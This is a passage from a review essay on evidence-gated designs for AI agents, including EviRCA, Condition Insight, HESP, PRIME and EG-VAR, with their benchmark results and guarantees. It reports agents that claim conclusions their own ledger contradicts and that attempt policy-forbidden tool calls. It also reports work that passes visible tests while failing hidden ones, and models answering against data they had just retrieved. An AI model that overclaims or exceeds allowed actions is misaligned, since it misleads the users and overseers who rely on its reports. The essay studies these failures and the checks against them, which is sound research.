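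These experiments show that some evidence is indispensable, but they don't isolate the effect of separating search from interpretation, because none of them tests a model that has the same cards and can also run code on the raw data. EviRCA's result also seems to contradict the poor results of partly fixed searches in Bi and colleagues' comparison. The results may differ because those agents could skip a whole source, whereas EviRCA runs its detectors on every source the system has.

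Most of EviRCA's remaining mistakes are errors of interpretation. Among failed cases with a single fault, the model mistook an affected component with a more prominent anomaly for the cause in 35%, chose the wrong reason in 21% and misread the chain of effects in 14%. The two models also failed largely on the same cases. *EviRCA* cites the poor results of Oracle Sampling as further evidence that knowing where to look is not enough. This evidence is weaker because Oracle Sampling gets only one call and a sample of the data, and either restriction could explain its failures.

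Gopal and Krishnan provide better evidence. They also had code extract the anomalies in advance, and gave every version of their agent the same evidence. They then added rules for telling faults apart, which a model had written after studying failures in a sister system with known answers. With these rules, the agent solved 35.9% of 78 Market cases, up from 14.1%. Since the evidence was the same, the gain can only have come from how the agent used the evidence it could reach.

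### A maintenance system with parallel rules

Industrial maintenance has sparser data than cloud software, and much of it is in technicians' notes. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Condition Insight, an IBM system that reviews the condition of equipment such as motors and recommends maintenance.

Code first assembles an evidence packet for each piece of equipment. The packet holds the equipment's age and status, a summary of past work orders, alerts, health scores and meter readings. Code also converts the readings into events. For a temperature gauge, these are abrupt jumps and values far from the average, and for a counter of running hours, they are resets, unusual rates and long periods without change. The packet also includes engineers' lists of how each component can fail. Code links these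 failures to past work orders by numerically comparing the meanings of the texts. This gives the same result every time, but it can still link a work order to the wrong failure.

The model writes its summary from this packet alone. It assigns one of three categories (Normal, Needs Attention or Not Enough Data), explains the choice, and lists findings and recommendations. Its instructions contain the criteria for each category, which include late work orders, emergency repairs, alerts and unusual meter readings. Separate code applies the same criteria as explicit rules, and the system compares the resulting category with the model's.

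Suppose a motor has three overdue work orders and had an emergency repair last week. The rules put it under Needs Attention. If the model describes the overdue work as routine and chooses Normal, the mismatch exposes the mistake. O'Donncha and colleagues use such mismatches to find reasoning errors and improve the instructions. They also report that the system revised or suppressed unsupported conclusions, but they don't specify which category a technician sees while the model and the rules still disagree. So although the rules are clearly external to the model, it is less clear that their result is binding on it, as Afoud and Wu's definition of verification requires.

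The rules also check only the category. A model could correctly choose Needs Attention but attribute the problem to the wrong bearing, and its category would still match the one from the rules. The categories would also match if the model and the rules both used a bad criterion. Because code can work out the category without the model, the model's choice is useful mainly as a test of whether it followed the criteria.

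The main measurement was how often the model's category agreed with the rules. Given the full packet but no criteria in its instructions, the model agreed in 70% of cases. With the criteria, agreement rose to 91% according to the paper's text, or 89% according to its table. The text and table also differ on the share of unsupported statements with the criteria, giving 0.8% and 0.2% respectively. Both figures are low, but they depend on the judgment of another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which checked each statement against the packet. The more detailed instructions also reduced the average number of findings from 4.9 to just over three.

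Agreement with the rules shows that the model follows instructions. None of the measures compares a diagnosis with what technicians later found in the machine, so the study can't show how often the system's explanations are true.

IBM offered Condition Insight as an early-access feature of a maintenance product. It gave advice but triggered no action. O'Donncha and colleagues also ran it on about 1,500 pieces of equipment of 16 types at 14 sites. A "substantial portion" fell under Not Enough Data, a form of abstention that is probably the right response to sparse records. Practitioners estimated that gathering the evidence for one item by hand takes 20 to 30 minutes, whereas the system takes 15 to 30 seconds. The comparison leaves out the time a person needs to check the result. Practitioners sometimes overrode the system, mainly because of local knowledge or planned changes that weren't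 in the packet, but the study doesn't report how often.

### Which job to give the model

EviRCA and Condition Insight both use fixed code to search for evidence and a model to interpret it. Other designs do the reverse. In *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026), an agent chooses the checks, and rules fixed in advance determine which conclusions the results allow. The agent's choices worked better than a fixed order of checks on a tight budget, but worse when the budget was doubled. In *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026), only the core of the proof checker Lean can mark a claim as verified.

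If sound, fixed rules determine the conclusions, an agent that searches badly will mostly abstain or reach weaker conclusions, whereas a model that determines the conclusions can draw a false diagnosis from complete evidence. For a company whose agents change live systems, a false diagnosis is usually the more harmful mistake, which is a reason to have rules determine the conclusions. However, someone must specify beforehand what evidence would establish each conclusion. This is feasible for "the record is complete" but much harder for "this service is the cause and the others are its victims".

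In *HESP*, Liu and Wang (2026) tested the two jobs separately on simulated security alerts. An agent had to pick the cause of each alert from a list of eight, and ten kinds of look-up were available at different prices. A controller, which is a program outside the model, could take over choosing look-ups, deciding when to stop, or both. It tracked the probability of each cause and picked the look-up expected to reduce uncertainty the most for its price. A case counted as solved if the agent named the right cause and cited an observation that only this cause produces.

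The smaller models failed in different ways. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters never ended its search and solved no cases. When the controller could end the investigation, it solved 86% of cases while still choosing its own look-ups. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters needed help with both stopping and choosing look-ups. The share of cases it solved rose from 8% to 69% when the controller could end the investigation, and to 92% when the controller also chose the look-ups.

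The larger models were better at choosing what to look up. Replacing the model's look-ups with random ones raised the success rate of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by 56 percentage points, but lowered the rates of the 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions by 22 and 28 points. When the controller could also stop the search, its informed choices beat random ones for all five models. So taking the search away from a capable model helps only if the replacement chooses look-ups well.

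The controller solved 92% of cases without a language model. Two of the larger models reached 100% when the controller chose the look-ups and the model decided when to stop. The controller sometimes concluded by elimination, while these models continued the search until they found direct evidence. This supports letting a capable model extend the search even when code runs it.

The simulation is much tidier than a real investigation. Most look-ups give predictable results, and Liu and Wang calculated the controller's probabilities from cases produced by the same simulator. They examined three public security datasets and found that none could test a method of investigation. The models tested are also far behind current ones. The experiment shows that searching and stopping can fail independently, but the size of the effects probably won't carry over.

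### Evidence that the first stage drops

The main objection to EviRCA's design is that later stages cannot verify evidence they never receive. *EviRCA* acknowledges this and describes the evidence layer as the limit on its performance. The true component was missing from the evidence in 22.5% of its failed single-fault cases. These cases were concentrated in network faults on Market, where the component was missing in 89.6% of failures, compared with 8.5% on Bank and none on Telecom.

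The paper responds that most failures happen after the right component has reached the model. That is true on average, but for Market's network faults a better interpreter would have almost nothing to interpret. The 22.5% may also understate the problem, because the right component can appear in the evidence without the signal that identifies its fault.

Gopal and Krishnan found an example of this with their own extraction code. A shop's cart service was failing because the network had to resend packets. The code extracted 253 anomalous readings for the service, but none concerned resent packets. It had set one threshold for resent packets across all servers, and the only server that crossed it did not host the cart service. Anyone reading the extracted evidence would have seen that the service was clearly in trouble, but would have had no sign that anything was missing.

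An extraction stage can also lose far more than EviRCA's does. Gopal and Krishnan rebuilt the first stage of GALA, an earlier system that ranks suspect components statistically before a model examines them. The rebuilt stage listed the faulty component in only 14 of 70 Market cases. Its list contains only individual copies of services, so it missed all 51 faults labelled at the level of a server or a whole service. In a full run on another 78 cases, the list included the right component 38 times, and the final answer named it in five of those. The final answer was also right in two cases where the component was not on the list, so a later stage that isn't confined to the list can sometimes recover what the first one dropped.

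EviRCA partly allows this. Its model can request a metric's values over time or a sample of logs for a component, and the tools show which metrics exist and where the detectors have no coverage. But something has to prompt the model to check those areas, and the cards point it to others.

Free exploration also misses evidence. In the runs that Gopal and Krishnan watched, RCA-agent often failed to examine all the files and tended to settle on the first anomaly it found. Its omissions can change from run to run, while fixed code makes the same omission every time, so the fault in the code is easier to find and repair. Until someone repairs it, though, every failure of that kind goes undiagnosed, and running the system again won't help.

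Finding such gaps by sampling what the screen rejected takes a lot of work. In the example with 1,000 metrics, the coarse filter leaves 902 unflagged, of which two are informative, so engineers would have to examine about 300 on average to find the first. It takes less work to cause known faults in a test system and check whether they appear on the cards, which is essentially how the benchmark exposed EviRCA's trouble with network faults. But this reveals only the kinds of gap that someone thought to test. If the specification for the checkout system listed only telemetry, the sale calendar would never reach a card, and no test with overloaded processors or dropped packets would show that it was missing.

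## PRIME: conclusions allowed only by rules fixed in advance

Khosravi and Huo published PRIME (Precommitted Rules for Inference from Minimal Evidence) in October 2026. It checks records against an organisation's requirements, for instance to decide whether a software vulnerability report contains enough information for analysts to investigate. The agent does the searching and fixed rules determine the conclusions, which reverses EviRCA's division of work.

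### Routes, ledger and rule

In the paper's invented example, a company accepts a vulnerability report if it has a description and either a severity rating with a curator-reviewed advisory or a link to a published security advisory. Suppose an agent finds that the curator's review is missing. It might accept the report anyway, although its checks don't justify that, or it might settle for the weaker finding that the report has a description, without trying the link. PRIME is meant to prevent both mistakes.

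It ranks the possible conclusions by strength and gives each one a set of evidence routes. A route is a combination of yes-or-no conditions that together justify the conclusion. Here acceptance has two:

- **Route 1:** description, severity rating, curator's review.
- **Route 2:** description, reference to a published advisory, web address for that reference.

The checker keeps a ledger in which every condition is unknown, established as true or established as false. It then applies one rule:

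Auth(z) = { c | ∃ d ⪰ c, ∃ p ∈ P(d) : z ⊨ p }

Here z is the ledger, P(d) is the set of routes to conclusion d, and d ⪰ c means that d is at least as strong as c. z ⊨ p means that the results recorded in the ledger establish every condition on route p. The checker allows a conclusion if those results complete at least one route to it or to a stronger one. The table shows one way the example could go.

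| Latest check | Result | State of the routes to acceptance | Strongest conclusion allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | Both open | None |
| Description | True | Both open | The report has a description |
| Curator's review | False | Route 1 blocked | The report has a description |
| Advisory reference | True | Route 2 lacks the web address | The report has a description |
| Web address | True | Route 2 complete | The report is ready for investigation |

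The severity rating is still unknown at the end, but Route 2 does not use it. An unknown condition counts as neither true nor false, so an agent gains nothing by skipping a check.

### From fixed rules to an answer

A review has four steps.

1. **Commit.** A person or a model writes the rules from the requirements alone, without seeing any values in the record. The checker confirms that the rules are well formed and stores a hash, a short code that would change if anyone edited them. Only then does it permit look-ups, so nobody can loosen the rules after a failed check.
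2. **Gate.** When the agent reports a conclusion, the checker refuses it unless the ledger allows it. Fixed templates produce the text that the user reads, so the model can't slip a stronger claim into the wording.
3. **Guide.** The checker finds the strongest conclusion that the remaining budget could still establish, picks the cheapest open route to it, and shows the agent the missing conditions. The agent may check something else. While a stronger conclusion is within reach, the checker holds back weaker ones and answers up to three attempts to stop with a reminder.
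4. **Complete.** If the agent stops anyway, the checker can run the missing look-ups itself. It cannot make judgments that require a model or a person.

The agent cannot release an unauthorised conclusion, whatever the model or prompt, provided that the checker records results faithfully and the templates add nothing. The agent controls neither the ledger nor the answer, and can only ask to run a check, report a conclusion or stop. The checker compares any reported conclusion with the ledger before accepting it. If checking ends without an accepted conclusion, the checker states the strongest conclusion that the ledger allows, or abstains if it allows none. An auditor with the rules and the ledger can repeat the comparison without rerunning the agent.

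An authorised conclusion can still be false, but only if the rules allow a false conclusion from correct evidence or the ledger contains a wrong value. Khosravi and Huo express this as a bound: the probability that a user sees a false conclusion is at most the probability of a faulty rule plus the probability of a wrong observation. A company can test the rules and the observations separately.

The paper also proves that completion finds the strongest conclusion the record supports when the rules and look-ups are correct, the location of the evidence is known, and the budget is large enough to check every open condition on the routes to that conclusion and to all stronger ones. A smaller budget can fail because PRIME tries the strongest conclusion first. In one example, it uses three look-ups on the top conclusion, finds the last condition false, and has no look-ups left for a two-step route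 that would have established the middle conclusion.

### Information against enforcement

Khosravi and Huo tested PRIME on SUFFICE, a benchmark they built from public records of software vulnerabilities, clinical trials, drug recalls and company finances. The main test had 480 tasks with three ranked conclusions each. A correct conclusion scores 33.3, 66.7 or 100 points depending on its strength. A conclusion is unsupported, and scores zero, if the source record does not meet its requirements. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-32B and could make 20 tool requests per task.

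| Version | Unsupported conclusions | Average score | Answered, where some conclusion was possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct agent | 13.0% | 17.9 | 59.0% |
| Agent shown the rules and its own ledger | 26.7% | 38.0 | 99.0% |
| Gate alone | 0% | 30.1 | 99.0% |
| Gate and guidance | 0% | 45.5 | 100% |
| Gate, guidance and completion | 0% | 59.2 | 100% |

The agent given the rules overclaimed twice as often as the plain agent, partly because it answered far more often. In 67 cases, it reported a conclusion even though its own ledger showed a failed check on every route.

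The information did make the agent more thorough. The plain agent reported a conclusion without completing a route to it in 56.9% of tasks, compared with 28.3% for the informed agent. The record failed to support the plain agent's conclusion in only 13.0% of tasks, so in about 44% of tasks the agent was right without having established its answer, and the gate blocks those answers too.

The benchmark guarantees the zeros because it scores conclusions by the same rules that PRIME enforces, and its look-ups always return the reference values. The experiment measures how often agents overclaim when nothing stops them and what drawbacks the gate has. The 26.7% is not an estimate for ordinary work, because Khosravi and Huo gave 199 of the 480 tasks requirements that the record could not meet.

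The models were also small or old by late 2026. Without the gate, gpt-oss-20b and Mistral-Small-24B, both from 2025, overclaimed in 17.7% and 19.4% of tasks. A current model might follow the rules much more reliably, which would shrink the gate's benefit without affecting its guarantee.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested agents that had an airline's written policy and booking tools that would carry out forbidden changes without an error message. Adding four gates, which are fixed rules that can block a tool call, raised gpt-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. The evidence for the newer gpt-5.2 is weaker. Its rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the paper does not replicate that result, and the lower end of the gain's confidence interval is close to zero. The gates blocked at least one call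 in 43 of the 250 gpt-5.2 runs, so the model was still attempting changes that the rules forbade. Adding rules can also add errors. One gate made no mistakes in 161 blocks, but another was correct in only 5% of its blocks.

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found a similar gap in decisions about when to stop searching. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters saw a running count of the results they had judged useless, but the count did not lead them to stop. When code disabled the failing tool after five such judgments, two models' decisions to give up followed the evidence.

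### The cost of refusal, and who should search

A gate by itself makes an agent less useful. The average score fell from 38.0 to 30.1 because the agent usually stopped at the first conclusion the checker permitted. Guidance raised the score above 38.0, and completion reached 59.2, the highest score possible with the records.

Filtering the agent's answer after it finished would have worked less well. Khosravi and Huo calculated that even a perfect filter with unlimited retries would score at most 43.5, because retrying changes what the agent reports but not which evidence it gathered. Ranking the conclusions also mattered, as the score dropped to 8.1 when the gate recognised only the strongest one.

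The language model contributed little to the best result. A script that followed the open routes without any model also scored 59.2. Even without completion, 35.0 of the 45.5 points came from conclusions that the checker produced after the agent had stopped. If code can locate every piece of evidence, a company hardly needs an agent to fetch it.

Khosravi and Huo therefore ran a version in which each condition came with a description and three fields that might hold the evidence. They compared PRIME's agent with a script that tried the fields in a fixed order. When the budget allowed only the fewest look-ups needed to reach the strongest conclusion, the agent scored 51.5 and the script 40.3. When they doubled the budget, the agent scored 48.8 and the script 58.5, because the agent tended to stop early while the script used the extra look-ups to keep trying fields after wrong guesses. Applying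 completion to the logged runs on the larger budget raised PRIME's score to 59.2.

The advantage on the tight budget also depended on the model. Qwen2.5-32B picked the right field first for 71.2% of conditions and gpt-oss-20b for 81.0%, compared with 33% for the fixed order. Mistral-Small-24B did so for 44.5%, and performed worse than the script even on the tight budget. As in Liu and Wang's experiment with security alerts, it makes sense to have a model that searches well do the search, but to use code to check whether it has searched enough.

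### Wrong observations and wrong rules

Khosravi and Huo replaced some look-ups with questions about text, so that some observations could be wrong. In 240 tasks, the agent had to read a passage and judge, for example, whether a trial admitted only adults. The checker accepted a judgment only if it came with a word-for-word quotation from the passage, and it rejected 72 of 370 attempts because the quotation was inexact. An agent can quote a passage exactly and still misread it, and 10.1% of the accepted judgments were wrong.

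PRIME reported unsupported conclusions in 4.6% of these tasks, about the same as the 4.2% for the informed agent without a gate. With the gate alone, the rate was 1.7%. Guidance contributed to the errors by prompting the agent to make more judgments, and the agent could misread something each time.

An attestation is a record in which a tool, person or model other than the claimant vouches for a value or judgment. In this test the agent had vouched for its own reading. Khosravi and Huo then asked the same model each question again, in a fresh conversation that contained only the condition and the passage, and accepted a judgment only if the two answers matched. Unsupported conclusions fell to 2 of the 240 tasks (0.8%). The second reading blocked 19 wrong judgments but also 46 right ones, and the average score fell from 57.5 to 55.1. That is probably a good trade for a company whose agent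 changes live systems. The second reading caught all 12 wrong judgments in the clinical records, but only 7 of 13 in the security advisories.

Another test exposed faulty rules. US regulations require results from many clinical trials to be submitted within a year of the primary completion date, according to the National Library of Medicine. Qwen2.5-32B turned the regulation's text into rules for three conclusions: the trial must report results, the results are due, and the sponsor submitted them late. Khosravi and Huo selected one set of rules using 600 registrations, then applied it unchanged to 1,999 others. They checked the conclusions against an independent tracker that uses data from the same registry.

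Seventy conclusions (3.5%) were stronger than the tracker's, and 55 of them involved a deadline extension missing from the rules. Under the regulation in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, a sponsor can certify before the deadline that it is seeking approval for a product. Results are then due 30 days after events such as the approval, and at most two years after the certification. The model was given those clauses but left them out of the rules. The checker could not detect the omission because it tests conclusions against the rules it has.

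Completion can make a faulty rule more harmful. On 600 of the registrations, PRIME reported unsupported conclusions in 0.3% of cases without completion and 3.2% with it. Without completion, the agent usually stopped at a weak conclusion that the faulty deadline rule did not affect.

### Other systems that gate claims on evidence

PRIME is one of several such designs. In *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026), an agent has to submit a certificate before it can finish, and fixed code compares the certificate with a task contract and an evidence ledger. Khosravi and Huo compared PRIME with four related systems that control different things:

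- **AgentSpec** mainly controls actions. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, let users write rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. One of their rules pauses a bank transfer for the user's approval if the recipient is not a relative.
- **ResearchLoop** controls which claims may enter a research paper. Xia and Wang (2026), in *ResearchLoop*, keep the ledger outside the agent, because an agent that keeps its own list can rewrite it or lose it when the conversation ends. In their 16-task study, the share of unsupported claims was 63% lower than with an ordinary prompt, but the difference across tasks was not statistically significant. A script counted a claim as supported if it came with a trace to evidence, which is weaker than showing that the evidence bears it out.
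- **Proof-or-Stop** controls when a coding task may advance to a stage such as "tested" or "done". In an experiment by Huang, Hsia and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-or-Stop*, work that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones got through in 14 of 1,800 runs when the agent merely had a reviewer, and in 2 of 1,800 when it had to pass the review.
- **HESP** controls when the investigation of a security alert ends. It concludes once one cause reaches a probability of 80% and a current observation supports it.

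Khosravi and Huo had to reimplement all four on their own tools and benchmark, mostly because usable code was not public. The table shows how these versions did on the 480 tasks.

| System | Tasks with a conclusion that its checks had not established | Average score | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, stopping the agent | 0% | 38.7 | 4.2 |
| AgentSpec, with self-examination | 0% | 40.1 | 5.8 |
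| ResearchLoop | 0% | 47.7 | 6.0 |
| Proof-or-Stop | 0% | 52.0 | 12.3 |
| HESP | 11.7% | 59.2 | 3.9 |
| PRIME without completion | 0% | 45.5 | 5.5 |
| PRIME with completion | 0% | 59.2 | 5.5 |

None of them reported a conclusion that the record contradicted, so the gate does not distinguish PRIME from them. Without completion, PRIME scored lower than three of the systems. It overtook ResearchLoop and Proof-or-Stop only with completion, when its checker ran the missing look-ups itself, which neither of them does. HESP equalled PRIME's best score by sometimes inferring a condition from how often it held in earlier cases. Those inferences were all correct here, but HESP fell to 49.0 under a stricter score that credits only what the system's own checks established. The comparison also favours PRIME because the benchmark consists of requirements that routes express well. HESP was built to find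 causes, and Khosravi and Huo had to replace its probability tables to make it fit the benchmark.

Evidence about a live system can also go out of date. Proof-or-Stop accepts only evidence that matches the current version of the code, and Liu and Wang designed HESP to reset its probabilities when an incident changes. SUFFICE's records never change, and in these experiments PRIME answered a repeated look-up with the stored result. PRIME would need a similar safeguard before anyone used it during an outage.

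### Which parts of a causal claim the rules can test

Khosravi and Huo tested no causal claims, but much of the checkout diagnosis would fit their method. Its first three parts can become conditions that code looks up:

- The configuration history contains a change to the payment waiting time at 14:02.
- The affected servers loaded the change before the first additional failure.
- The failed requests broke off after one second of waiting for the payment service.

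The first condition has to name the setting, or a change to some other setting would satisfy it. A route that requires all three conditions would let an agent conclude that errors rose after the change, along a path that the change affects. It would also stop an agent from asserting a path without examining the calls between services, as agents did in more than half of the failed diagnoses that Lu and colleagues studied.

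No record has a field for the remaining part, that the errors would not have risen without the change. A company could still write routes to it. One might require a successful trial of the old setting on randomly chosen servers, and another a fair comparison between servers with and without the new setting. The ledger would then show whether someone had run the test and how it came out. Whoever writes the rules has to judge beforehand whether that result is enough to establish a cause. PRIME doesn't check whether the rules are right, only whether they are well formed.

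Suppose a laxer route allowed the causal conclusion whenever the three conditions held and the configuration history contained no other change within the hour. All of this is true in the sale scenario, so PRIME would release a false diagnosis even though the ledger contained no errors. Adding the sale calendar to the route would prevent this mistake, but the route's author would have to think of sales in advance, and no list of possible confounders is complete.

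HESP tracks the probability of each competing cause, which is closer to how an engineer would reason. In one of Liu and Wang's cases, an alert about failed logins and web errors began with nine candidate causes at 11% each. After three look-ups, the last of which found an administration panel open to the public, that cause had a probability of 97%. The probabilities came from earlier runs in which the causes were known. When the models supplied the probabilities themselves, HESP solved only 7% to 38% of cases. The candidates include "other", but the earlier runs contained no examples of it, so HESP has little basis for recognising a cause that nobody listed.

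For most operational incidents, a cautious company would therefore write rules that require an intervention or a sound comparison before an agent can conclude that "the change caused the errors."

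## EG-VAR: claims proved from recorded tool outputs

PRIME's checker only has to compare a list of conditions with a ledger. Many operational claims, such as "6% of checkouts failed after 14:05", also need calculation. An agent can look up every number correctly and still combine them wrongly. EG-VAR, which Junyu Ren describes in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (July 2026), requires a formal proof that the answer follows from recorded tool outputs. If no proof passes, the system abstains.

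### What a proof assistant does

Lean is a proof assistant, a program for writing statements and proofs as code that a computer can check. A mathematician or a language model can write the proof, and helper programs called tactics can fill in routine steps. According to the Lean Language Reference, Lean's manual, the kernel is a minimal core that only checks finished proofs. A bug in a tactic therefore can't make the kernel accept an invalid proof.

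Every proof starts from axioms, which are statements Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones, and users can add more. If someone adds the axiom "the checkout service has 40 servers", the kernel will accept whatever follows from it, even if the service has 30. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore recommends listing the axioms behind a theorem. It also distinguishes what a theorem means from whether its proof is valid.

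EG-VAR needs added axioms, because logic alone can't establish what a table contains. Much of its design controls which axioms can enter a proof.

### The four layers

1. **Tools.** Ordinary code answers a fixed set of queries, such as looking up a cell or adding up a column for the rows that match a filter. The runtime, the program that runs these tools, issues an attestation with the query, the source and the result. The model can request a query but can't create an attestation.
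2. **Rules for each source.** A tool establishes only what the table stores, for instance that a cell in the "state" column contains "alabama". Rules called lifts turn stored values into statements about the world, such as "Alabama has the highest HIV incidence rate". They enter Lean as axioms, so someone has to review them beforehand.
3. **The kernel.** Lean checks the whole derivation. A claim can become Verified only if the derivation starts from attested tool outputs.
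4. **The model.** A language model chooses the queries, proposes an answer and writes the proof. EG-VAR treats it as untrusted. When the kernel rejects a proof, its error messages help the model revise it, up to a fixed number of steps.

In one of Ren's examples, the question is which crater in a table has the largest diameter. The formal goal requires a name, a value, and verified evidence that the crater with that name has the largest diameter and that its diameter equals the value. The model requests the row with the largest diameter and the name in that row. The tool returns 78 kilometres and "cleopatra", and the runtime attests both.

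These are still only facts about cells. Under a rule for this table, if a row holds the largest value in a column, its "name" cell identifies the crater with that value. The model applies the rule to the two attested facts and submits "cleopatra" with the proof. The kernel accepts the proof, and the system publishes the name as its answer.

If the model had submitted another name, the kernel would have rejected the proof because nothing would have connected that name to the attested row. EG-VAR also abstains if the table lacks a rule that the goal needs. In one such case, the same model with ordinary tools ran a related calculation and happened to get the right answer.

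### Evidence grades

EG-VAR grades evidence as Verified, Supported, Plausible or Speculative. A step in a proof can lower a grade but never raise it. A value might drop to Supported because it is out of date or another source contradicts it. A model's own rule of thumb can enter only as Plausible or Speculative.

A conclusion can be graded no higher than its weakest premise. If an agent estimates the shop's lost revenue by multiplying a Verified count of 1,200 failed checkouts by a Plausible guess at the average order value, the estimate is Plausible at best. Without this rule, an agent could use a guess in a calculation and release the result as Verified.

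The grades rank evidence but do not measure probability. If a conclusion needs two independent premises that are each 80% likely, the chance that both are true is only 64%, yet the conclusion can get the same grade as the premises. Ren's experiments measured Verified answers and abstentions, but Ren left conflicts between sources for later work.

### What the two theorems guarantee

Ren's first theorem states that a Verified answer depends only on permitted axioms, and that every axiom about the data matches a logged tool call. The argument has three steps:

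- The kernel accepts a proof only if it follows from the axioms in the file.
- A script lists those axioms and rejects any that do not belong to EG-VAR's fixed library, Lean's three standard axioms, the tool outputs or the rules for the source.
- Inspection of the Python function that writes the file shows that it adds a tool output only after the runtime has logged a successful call.

The second theorem states that, given those axioms, every accepted inference step is valid. Together, the two theorems rule out a Verified answer that no tool call supports, even if the model invents things. They do not rule out three other sources of error.

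The formal goal may be a mistranslation of what the user asked. *EG-VAR*, a companion paper, describes this as checking an answer against the wrong claim.

EG-VAR could prove a false claim if one of its rules misread the data. For example, if the crater table had a column of discoverers and a rule treated it as the column of crater names, EG-VAR could prove that the largest crater's name is its discoverer's name. Ren calls the rules "audited", but a Claude model drafted them and a GPT model reviewed them, and then Lean checked their form. Ren looked at acceptance rates and recurring faults for whole batches, and edited no individual rule. A company that let agents act on such proofs would need people to review the rules more closely.

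The tools attest whatever data the source contains, including errors. If a monitoring system records seconds as milliseconds, a proof about response times will be valid, but the answer will be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

The theorems also assume that the kernel works. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two bugs that let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted, according to the Lean Language Reference's release notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) and *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that only makes mistakes is unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident, but the reference groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends a sandbox and an independent second checker. EG-VAR's audit reruns Lean and lists the axioms, which is a weaker test.

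A smaller problem is that one of Ren's worked proofs depends on an axiom that is not on Ren's list of permitted ones. The proof combines four attested sums to show that (17 + 19) − (2 + 0) = 34, and has Lean's compiler do the final arithmetic. Lean accepts the compiler's result without proving it and records an extra axiom for it. A strict audit should therefore reject the proof, although Ren reports that all the proofs in the main test passed.

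### Results when the goal is supplied

The main test used 120 questions from TableBench, a public set of questions about tables. A pipeline of language models selected questions it classified as unambiguous and wrote a formal goal for each. Ren also altered some tables to contradict well-known facts and asked which of two things was larger or smaller. Some changes were extreme, such as giving Egypt a population of 12, while others changed a value by 10% to 25%. The results table shows how many answers matched the data in the question's table.

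| Set-up | Original tables, Sonnet 4.6 | Extreme changes, Sonnet 4.6 | Extreme changes, Haiku 4.5 | Slight changes, Sonnet 4.6 | Slight changes, Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the table, no tools | 107 of 120 | 16 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Model with the same tools as EG-VAR | 114 of 120 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| EG-VAR with a supplied goal | 120 of 120 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

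Ren describes the missing-rule case as a question from this test on which EG-VAR abstained. That seems inconsistent with its perfect score on the original tables.

The six-question lead also partly reflects the goals supplied to EG-VAR, not just proof-checking. One question asked, "Which time has the lowest local magnitude?" The model with tools gave a time of day, but the reference answer was a date, which EG-VAR's goal had already specified. In other cases, the model with tools dropped a filter or averaged the wrong rows, where the goal specified the right ones. Ren did not give the model with tools an equally precise question in words, so the test can't separate the benefit of the proof from that of the goal.

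On the altered tables, Sonnet sometimes gave answers that contradicted the values it had just looked up. It retrieved 12 for Egypt and about 25 million for Yemen, then answered that Egypt had more people. It also did this when the question began "According to the table below". When Sonnet had tools and the table values were changed to extremes, all its errors concerned country populations. Before the test, Ren had set a target of finding such errors in at least three of five subject areas, and reports that this panel missed it. Haiku, a less capable model, gave answers that matched the tool outputs every time, without any proof.

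Sonnet's answer about Egypt was also true of the real world, whereas EG-VAR's was not. Faithfulness to a source is useful only if the source is right. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite failure in four small instruction-tuned models. When a tool returned a wrong answer to a question the models could already answer correctly, they kept the right answer in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases. The study's human annotators generally preferred a response that pointed out the disagreement. An engineer who saw a population of 12, or a similarly implausible value in a server log, would probably want it pointed out too.

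### When the model writes the goal

In practice, nobody writes a formal goal before an engineer asks a question. Ren therefore repeated the 120 questions with Sonnet translating each one into Lean. Ren then ran a more capable model, Opus 4.7, but only on nine questions that Sonnet had mistranslated or given up on. The Opus column keeps Sonnet's results for the other questions, on the assumption that Opus would get the same ones.

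| Outcome | Sonnet 4.6 | With Opus 4.7 on nine questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 84.2% | 87.5% |
| Answered another defensible reading | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Error in the benchmark | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Translation error | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Abstained | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| Gave up | 4.2% | 0.0% |

Sonnet with the same tools and no proofs answered 95.0% correctly. Even with credit for the alternative readings and the benchmark's errors, EG-VAR reaches only 90.0%. Some of the shortfall is withheld answers, which are less harmful than wrong ones. But the kernel also accepted nine answers that differed from the reference, compared with six from Sonnet without proofs. Four of the nine were due to translation errors and five to a second reading of the question. In this test, a Verified answer was no more likely to match the reference than an unproved one. The second readings also cast doubt on how the questions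 were selected, since these questions were supposed to be unambiguous.

The translation errors look like ordinary slips. Asked how many hurricanes occurred in September, Sonnet required the month column to equal "September", although the column's entries also contained years, so EG-VAR proved an answer of 9 instead of 19. Asked about the top five oil and gas companies, Sonnet averaged all the companies instead of only the top five. For a question about mountains in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, it left out the country, although it had written in its notes that the country was included. Code could catch that mismatch by comparing the notes with the goal, but Ren leaves this check for later work.

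Current models probably translate better. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had models translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. An agent running GPT-5.2 produced valid Lean for 87.2% of them, but two model judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the gap came from real errors. One of the judges accepted 83% of the translations by each of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which worked without tools. A closer review by other model runs found only 4 translation errors among the 54 valid translations that the judge had rejected. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations, so they may contain more errors.

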